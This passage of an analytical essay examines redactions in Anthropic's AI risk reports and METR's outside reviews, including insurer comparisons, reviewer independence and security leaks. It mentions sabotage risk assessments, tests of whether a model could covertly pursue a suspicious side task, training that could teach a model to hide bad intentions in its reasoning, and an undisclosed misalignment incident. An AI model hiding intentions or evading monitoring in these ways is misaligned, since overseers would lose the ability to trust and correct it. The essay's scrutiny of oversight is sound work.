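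The danger of speeding up rivals can hardly justify the difference in wording, whatever Anthropic's reason for it was. No rival could train a better model by learning that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two rather than simply below two. By November, Anthropic was willing to let METR publish a headline estimate of about two for the rate of progress, and AP (2026) reported it the same day.

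### What rivals could already read

Anthropic had published several figures about its own acceleration earlier in the year. A chart in its *When AI builds itself* shows how much code each person contributed per quarter from 2021 to the second quarter of 2026, and marks when staff got access to Claude Mythos Preview. By the end, engineers were producing about eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

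Tom's Hardware also reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. It adds that Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

If news of rapid progress makes rivals work faster, these numbers should have done so. A competitor that sees the figure of 52 learns that AI can improve training code far more than it may have thought, and has a reason to try the same with its own models. It could also have used the published figures to get close to the estimate in the private risk report. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56% of the time it took before, which makes the researcher about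 1.8 times as fast. Half is a guess, but rivals can make a better one by looking at how their own staff spend their time.

Anthropic could reply that it published results and withheld methods. Readers can't tell from the figure of 52 which code changes produced it. This distinction would justify cutting details of how the company gets around its bottlenecks. But estimates of algorithmic progress are also results, so it would justify cutting them only if readers could infer something about the methods from them.

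Anthropic published the figures days after it had filed to go public, when evidence of rapid progress would have interested investors. It may also have wanted to warn people about AI that helps to build its successors, and it could have published the same chart for both reasons. But if a company publishes measures of its speed when they help it, and then describes other measures as too dangerous for rivals to see, it should explain the difference.

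### What the public loses

METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives readers another reason to want to see the evidence themselves.

Outside scrutiny had already once improved the argument about AI speeding up research. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR could raise this objection because it could read Anthropic's argument. Other researchers might find similar gaps in METR's reasoning about the acceleration, but only where they can see what that reasoning is based on.

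Evaluators don't always face this problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from misaligned AI agents inside their companies. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the four was important to its conclusions. Evidence about research speed may be harder to publish, because much of what shows that a company is progressing quickly also concerns how it does so.

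In September, before METR's assessment appeared, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, made the case for publishing evidence in an essay written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should go beyond checking claims, and should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to rely on their judgement on difficult questions.

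One of Cotra's reasons for disclosure is that it helps rivals learn safety practices, which is an argument against telling them as little as possible. Researchers at AI companies read other companies' papers, system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies train models to behave well and monitor them. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share such details in private, and Cotra says that attempts to do so have run into serious trouble. Public documents are therefore the main way developers learn these practices from each other, but Cotra thinks most of them aren't detailed enough to be very helpful.

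If a rival learns from a report how to catch a misbehaving model, the public benefits too. A developer that withholds information to avoid speeding up rivals should therefore cut what would make rivals' models more capable and leave in what would make them safer. Some information could do both. For example, a better monitoring method might also speed up a rival's research, because a company that can monitor its agents reliably can let them work longer without supervision. The developer should therefore judge each passage separately instead of removing all the safety information.

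Cotra also argues that publication brings in people with different incentives. Outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control over AI as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than a company's employees from developing it faster. With the details published, they could also judge the evaluators, since a careless or overly friendly investigation is hard to spot when outsiders see only the verdict.

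Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not publish its prompts or code. The disagreement with Anthropic is therefore about how much to cut and who should have to justify the cuts. Other scientists are supposed to be able to evaluate the assessment, and a majority of the most informative evidence is a lot to remove from it.

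### Could disclosure slow development down?

Evidence that could speed up rival developers could also persuade governments and companies to slow down. Developers who worry about helping their rivals usually overlook this second effect. Brinsa notes that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged AI companies to move more slowly, arguing that AI models were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. METR's evidence bears directly on his argument.

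A developer can't conclude that secrecy gives the world more time if it counts only the months that publication would save its rivals. Suppose that publishing the evidence would bring forward the whole industry's next models by three months, but would also strengthen the case for an agreement that delayed every developer by three years. Publication would then slow development on average if it raised the chance of such an agreement by more than about 8 percentage points (3 months divided by 36). Nobody knows the real numbers, and an agreement might be so unlikely that no evidence could bring it about.

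Delaying publication would solve part of the problem. Rivals discover many methods for themselves, and employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, so the advantage that secrecy protects shrinks with time. It should shrink faster when research speeds up. If the pace of progress has doubled, a year-old method is about as dated as a two-year-old method used to be. Anthropic could have promised to release the redacted evidence after a year, or once its next generation of models was on sale.

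However, delaying disclosure also has a drawback. Brinsa points out that when a model helps to build its successor, any oversight has to happen in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. A year's delay may be acceptable for a description of how Anthropic fixed a bottleneck, but it would be far too long for news that its research had doubled in speed, or that its experts disagreed about whether it had.

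### Why an insurer could not make this argument

An insurer that learns from a rival's report usually becomes a better insurer. It might price storms more accurately or offer cheaper cover to fish farms. The rival loses business, which may be enough for it to withhold the information under Article 53 of Solvency II. It doesn't have to claim that anyone else would suffer, which would be hard to argue because customers generally benefit when insurers improve.

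The nearest thing to a dangerous race in insurance is a price war. If an insurer published the price it pays for reinsurance, a rival could use the figure to undercut it. The two might then keep cutting prices until neither collected enough to cover its claims, leaving policyholders with two weak insurers. But a company can charge too little without reading a rival's report. The rival must also hold enough capital for the risks it takes on, and its supervisor can intervene if it doesn't.

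Copying could also make insurers fail together. If one of ten insurers uses a badly wrong model of flood losses, it may fail, but if the other nine have copied the model from its report, all ten may fail. An insurer could therefore argue that secrecy makes the industry safer by keeping its models varied. Article 53 doesn't include this among its grounds for withholding information, and a supervisor that noticed every insurer using the same model could address the problem more directly by asking them to test it against others. Publication might also let an outsider find the mistake before a flood occurs.

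In both cases the danger is that insurers will be unable to pay, and European law already requires every insurer to hold capital against that risk. Rival AI developers face no equivalent requirement to have safeguards ready before their models become more capable. Anthropic can therefore point to a harm that nobody else is sure to prevent, which an insurer worried about its competitors cannot do.

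## Who checks that a stated reason is genuine?

An insurer's supervisor checks the insurer's reasons for withholding information before the report comes out, but no rule requires anyone to do the same for an AI developer's public report. Anthropic has let METR read the redacted passages in some of its reports and comment on them publicly, and METR found the redactions in two of those reports reasonable. But METR needed Anthropic's permission to read the passages, and for much of that time Anthropic could have blocked METR's comments.

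A company can use any of the grounds for withholding information as a pretext. Suppose a developer's main safeguard fails a test, and the developer redacts the result to avoid embarrassment but cites "public safety" in a footnote. The same footnote could accompany redacted instructions for making nerve gas, and only someone who has read the redacted passage can tell the two cases apart.

### What each kind of check can catch

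Prior permission, which insurers need under Article 53, puts the burden of proof on the company. A public note at each gap is much cheaper, and it turns a false reason into a false public statement that somebody might later expose. Whether that deters a company depends on the stakes. A company profits from a pretext when

G > p × L,

where G is what it gains by hiding the passage, p is the chance that someone exposes the pretext, and L is what exposure would cost. Suppose hiding a bad result saves a developer $20 million in sales. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't deter it even if exposure were certain. If exposure also drove away enough customers to bring the total cost to $200 million, a chance of more than 10% would be enough. But a note alone leaves p close to zero, because readers still can't see the passage.

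Letting staff read the full text makes a pretext more likely to be caught. If each of 200 employees had an independent 1% chance of recognising a pretext and objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. But real employees don't act independently, because they hear the same explanation from the same managers and a bad result could hurt all of their careers. An objection also has to reach someone who will act on it.

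A public authority could check a company's reasons for withholding text without relying on the company's staff, but it would need both the reasons and the withheld passages. The EU's AI Office gets the passages but no reasons, and California gets only the reasons. Hattingh's proposal to have the attorney general review redactions would fix this in the American states.

### When Anthropic has to bring in an outsider

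Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to sharing each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. It requires an external review only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. In essence, a report is significantly redacted if the cuts keep outside researchers from judging the risk for themselves, and a model is highly capable if it could automate AI research.

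Because both conditions must hold, Anthropic could redact half of a report on a weaker model without bringing in an outside reviewer. That exemption is hard to defend, since a model that can't automate research may still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The exemption for a lightly redacted report on a stronger model makes more sense, because outsiders can review that report on their own.

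Anthropic applies both definitions itself. To decide whether its cuts are significant, it has to predict what other people could work out without the missing text, which is hard for someone who has read it. Its judgments about capability can also be disputed. METR, for example, questioned whether the models in the August report were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold.

As a partial remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors of Anthropic, can now demand an outside audit of a risk report. The Next Web noted in August that the Trust hadn't done so. Anthropic has nonetheless let METR review all or part of four reports since 2025, so the Trust's power will matter most when Anthropic doesn't want to share a report.

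Reviews can also come late. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August report about ten and twelve weeks after the report. Since Anthropic plans a new report every three to six months, readers may not learn that a redaction was unjustified until the next report is almost due.

### Four questions about a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to judge the redactions in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by four criteria, and METR used them again in 2026:

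- **Scope:** What kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** Does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave in public?
- **Balance:** Do the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** Do any of the cuts bear on the reviewer's substantive disagreements with the report?

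A reviewer needs to check whether a stated reason is true and whether it outweighs the public's need for the information. For example, a dangerous capability may really be a trade secret, but the public needs to know about it.

The question about materiality is too narrow because it covers only redactions that bear on a reviewer's disagreement with the report. A reviewer might agree with a report only because of a redacted passage, and readers of the public version would then lack the evidence that persuaded the reviewer. In its review of the pilot report, METR sensibly answered a broader question and named the redactions that mattered to its assessment as a whole.

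The expertise a reviewer needs depends on the reason given for withholding. A reviewer may only have to read the contract to check a claim about a confidentiality clause, but it needs biologists to check a claim about biological misuse. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The hardest claim to check is that publishing a passage would speed up rivals, because the reviewer has to know what the rivals already know. METR may be unusually well placed to judge this because it has seen confidential information from several developers. But METR could hardly tell Anthropic that a competitor had already discovered the same method, since that would reveal the competitor's secret.

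### What METR found behind the redactions

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. METR agreed that these details would plausibly help competitors, and thought publishing them would do little for transparency or safety, or even do harm. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred.

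Some of these small redactions removed important details of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR needed these details to judge how capable Opus 4 was and whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1. It asked Anthropic to summarise them for the public. The final version stated that Anthropic had given METR details of the difference between the two Opus models and an estimate of the increase in effective compute, which measures how much computation the same performance would have needed if methods had not improved.

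Readers therefore learned what kind of evidence existed, but not the figures. METR agreed with withholding the figures and said that no other redactions were material to its assessment. But METR couldn't directly verify the compute estimates, so even the reviewer partly had to trust Anthropic. The case also shows why Anthropic can't judge whether a report is significantly redacted by how much text is missing.

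The report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). Anthropic attributed four to protecting intellectual property and one to public safety. METR broadly accepted these labels, but noted that one of the four passages was commercially sensitive without containing intellectual property. METR also thought "public safety and operational security" would describe the fifth redaction better.

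The exact label can matter, even if these corrections sound minor. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it requires, but not everything that is commercially sensitive. If a company uses "intellectual property" for both, readers can't tell whether it has stayed within the law. METR found that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little harm to itself.

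METR didn't report a pretext in either review. This is decent evidence that the stated reasons for the redactions it read were genuine. It is weaker evidence about reports that no outsider reads, because Anthropic knew that METR would see these passages and so had a good reason not to invent a justification.

### Information that nobody redacted

A reviewer that only compares the full report with the public version will miss anything the company left out of both. In March, METR said it had not assessed whether Anthropic should have included the facts it had shared only in private correspondence.

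Some of those facts were useful. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives that might teach a model to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. It also told METR about problems with the method of an experiment that tested whether Opus 4.6 could secretly carry out a suspicious side task. METR published both facts in its review. Human checks of the unscanned environments reassured METR, but the flawed experiment made it slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

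A reviewer can also discover that the company is mistaken. For the pilot report, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not rewarded or punished the model for what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. Such training could have taught the model to hide bad intentions. Anthropic first replied that any such reward or punishment was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it may not have been, and revised parts of the report.

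METR wanted to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It managed only one interview before it published the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good because a company that gave a false answer would have to make sure each employee gave the same one.

Misleading summaries can be as hard to spot as missing facts. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic wrote that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The original answers were in the model's system card, so any outsider could have noticed the discrepancy. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that Anthropic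 had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

### The incident missing from the August report

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic redacted one incident entirely and published a criticism of that decision by one of its own models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. In a 24-minute review, the model called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms.

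One objection was that the redacted incident was among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. The model wrote that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Such a version might have described the type of behaviour, its severity and how long Anthropic took to notice it, without identifying the system involved.

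Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail. Those two concerned an overly reassuring section and a failed mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, not the omitted incident, so Anthropic apparently didn't plan to restore it.

Readers learned from this that the gap was important, which they couldn't have known from the redaction alone. It is still a strange check, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what to ask it, and decided whether to print the answer. The model's review also disclosed a conflict of interest, since the model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models. A critical answer is more credible than a favourable one here, because Anthropic had nothing obvious to gain by publishing it. But if a later report contains no such criticism, readers won't know whether the model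 produced none or Anthropic left it out.

METR reviewed the same section. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of the report. They had less evidence than the model because they couldn't search Anthropic's messages for anything that the internal version had also left out.

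### From a veto to a right to redact

METR published that review on 20 October. Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any of their conclusions.

Anthropic had a general veto over the March review as well. METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how training had changed between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and said this didn't affect any major conclusion. The 2025 review had gone through a similar publication check under a nondisclosure agreement. METR informally understood that Anthropic would check for leaked secrets, not decide whether to approve the conclusions, and Anthropic made no changes.

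Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its veto to stop any of these reviews, but a reviewer that fears having its whole review blocked may soften a paragraph in advance. METR had two partial protections against this in March. Anthropic let it say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR also published separate reviews of the original report and the revised one, so readers can see which objections disappeared after Anthropic revised its text. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original.

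Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions.

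The terms of METR's two November publications allowed it to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. These rights cover materiality and part of scope. METR's summary of the terms doesn't mention a right to say whether Anthropic's reasons were true or good enough, which would expose a pretext.

Anthropic removed almost nothing from the reviews it could veto, but it removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration assessment, whose conclusions it couldn't veto. The most likely explanation is that METR had seen far more confidential information. A reviewer that spends weeks inside a company learns more secrets than one that reads only a finished report. Better access can therefore make a reviewer's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

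### What other developers allow

No other developer appears to have asked an outsider to read the redacted passages in its own risk report and publicly judge its reasons for the redactions. Some have accepted a more limited check on reports that METR writes.

According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR began its *Frontier Risk Report* by writing private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could then approve the non-public evidence METR used, but METR could still state publicly whether redactions mattered to its conclusions.

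OpenAI accepted a similar statement about the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's summary, which says that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the post noted it. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher worked at OpenAI's premises over six days.

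These statements reassure readers that the published evidence supports the conclusions. They don't cover system cards and other reports that the companies write themselves, where a company might have more reason to hide something. OpenAI responded to a list of assumptions for METR's evaluation of GPT-5, much as Anthropic did for its pilot report. These responses are a check on undisclosed facts about a model, but not on the reasons for withholding them.

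### Can a reviewer afford to object?

METR depends on developers for access, and it has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this and other weaknesses make METR incapable of checking Anthropic. According to SE Gyges, METR is too small, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

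Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational dependence is hard to avoid when a reviewer can't work without the company's models, documents and permission. Developers can also give reviewers material support. METR mentions in its account of a security breach that an unnamed developer had given it free model credits worth about $600,000.

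METR's published work looks independent. It has criticised both the evidence in Anthropic's February report and the redactions in November. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in each of its reviews. That may be because the ratings were right, but a company can easily tolerate a reviewer that criticises its reasoning and accepts the result. METR's independence will be tested harder when it thinks that a model is too dangerous to use or that a redaction is dishonest.

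SE Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor can order a bank to make changes and can return the next year whether or not the bank liked its last report. METR can do neither. Its only sanction is to tell the public, which has some force because Anthropic has publicly tied its credibility to outside evaluation. Anthropic could drop a less well-known reviewer with little embarrassment.

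Several reviewers would help if they didn't all depend on the same company's goodwill. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with Hugging Face and others in October. But if Anthropic picks them all, it can still favour the ones that object least. A regulator could appoint the reviewers instead, or the company could promise them access for a fixed number of years.

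### Reviewers can leak

Each outsider who reads a secret might expose it. METR (2026) described two security incidents in an August note. It holds data ranging from public material to what it calls highly sensitive information, such as details of model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. This sensitive information is much the same as what companies redact.

In March 2026, an attacker found a server that a METR researcher had set up on a personal account. A flaw in the researcher's AI-written application had silently turned off its login protection. The attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice for a while, partly because its normal work uses enormous amounts of computing. The researcher had no access to sensitive information, so the attacker got none.

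The second incident came closer to exposing secrets. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way to query a database of unpublished evaluation results. The database was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive data. An independent researcher reported the flaw. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read anything private.

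METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto separate infrastructure. It already had six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). The May incident shows the limits of such rules, because secrets can leak from a system that nobody thinks contains any.

These incidents give companies a reason to be careful, but not a strong reason to refuse review. Anthropic already promises to show its unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, so six more readers would increase the number by at most 3%. A reviewer's computers are a bigger concern than its people, because the computers give attackers another network to break into, and that network might hold several rival companies' secrets. Anthropic's October arrangement reduces this risk by having METR's team work on Anthropic's equipment. But the company may then control the reviewer's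 evidence as well as its access.

### Giving the full text to the government

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that developers can give sensitive material to the government at little risk. This is most convincing for commercial secrets. Officials don't sell AI models, and insurance supervisors already hold the reinsurance terms and pricing methods that insurers keep from competitors. A public authority can also have a legal right to the text, in which case, unlike METR, it doesn't have to worry about losing future access.

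The risk is larger for information that could help someone misuse a model. If a government office leaked the details of an unrepaired weakness, people outside the company could be harmed, and officials can misconfigure a database as easily as METR did. But officials wouldn't need to keep those details to check most reasons. An inspector could read the withheld passage at the company, confirm that it describes an unrepaired weakness, and leave with only a note of when the developer expects to have repaired it.

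Anthropic has taken a stricter view with the British Parliament than the California experts took. On 27 November 2026, the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to ask about the redactions in METR's acceleration assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

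Refusing to give the evidence to a parliamentary committee is easier to defend than refusing a regulator would be, because committees exist largely to question people in public, and this one published White's letter. But METR's staff have seen the evidence, so Anthropic evidently accepts that some outsiders can read it safely. White's letter praises the company's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests unreleased models. Anthropic could let the institute read the omitted evidence in confidence and tell the committee whether the stated reason holds for each cut.
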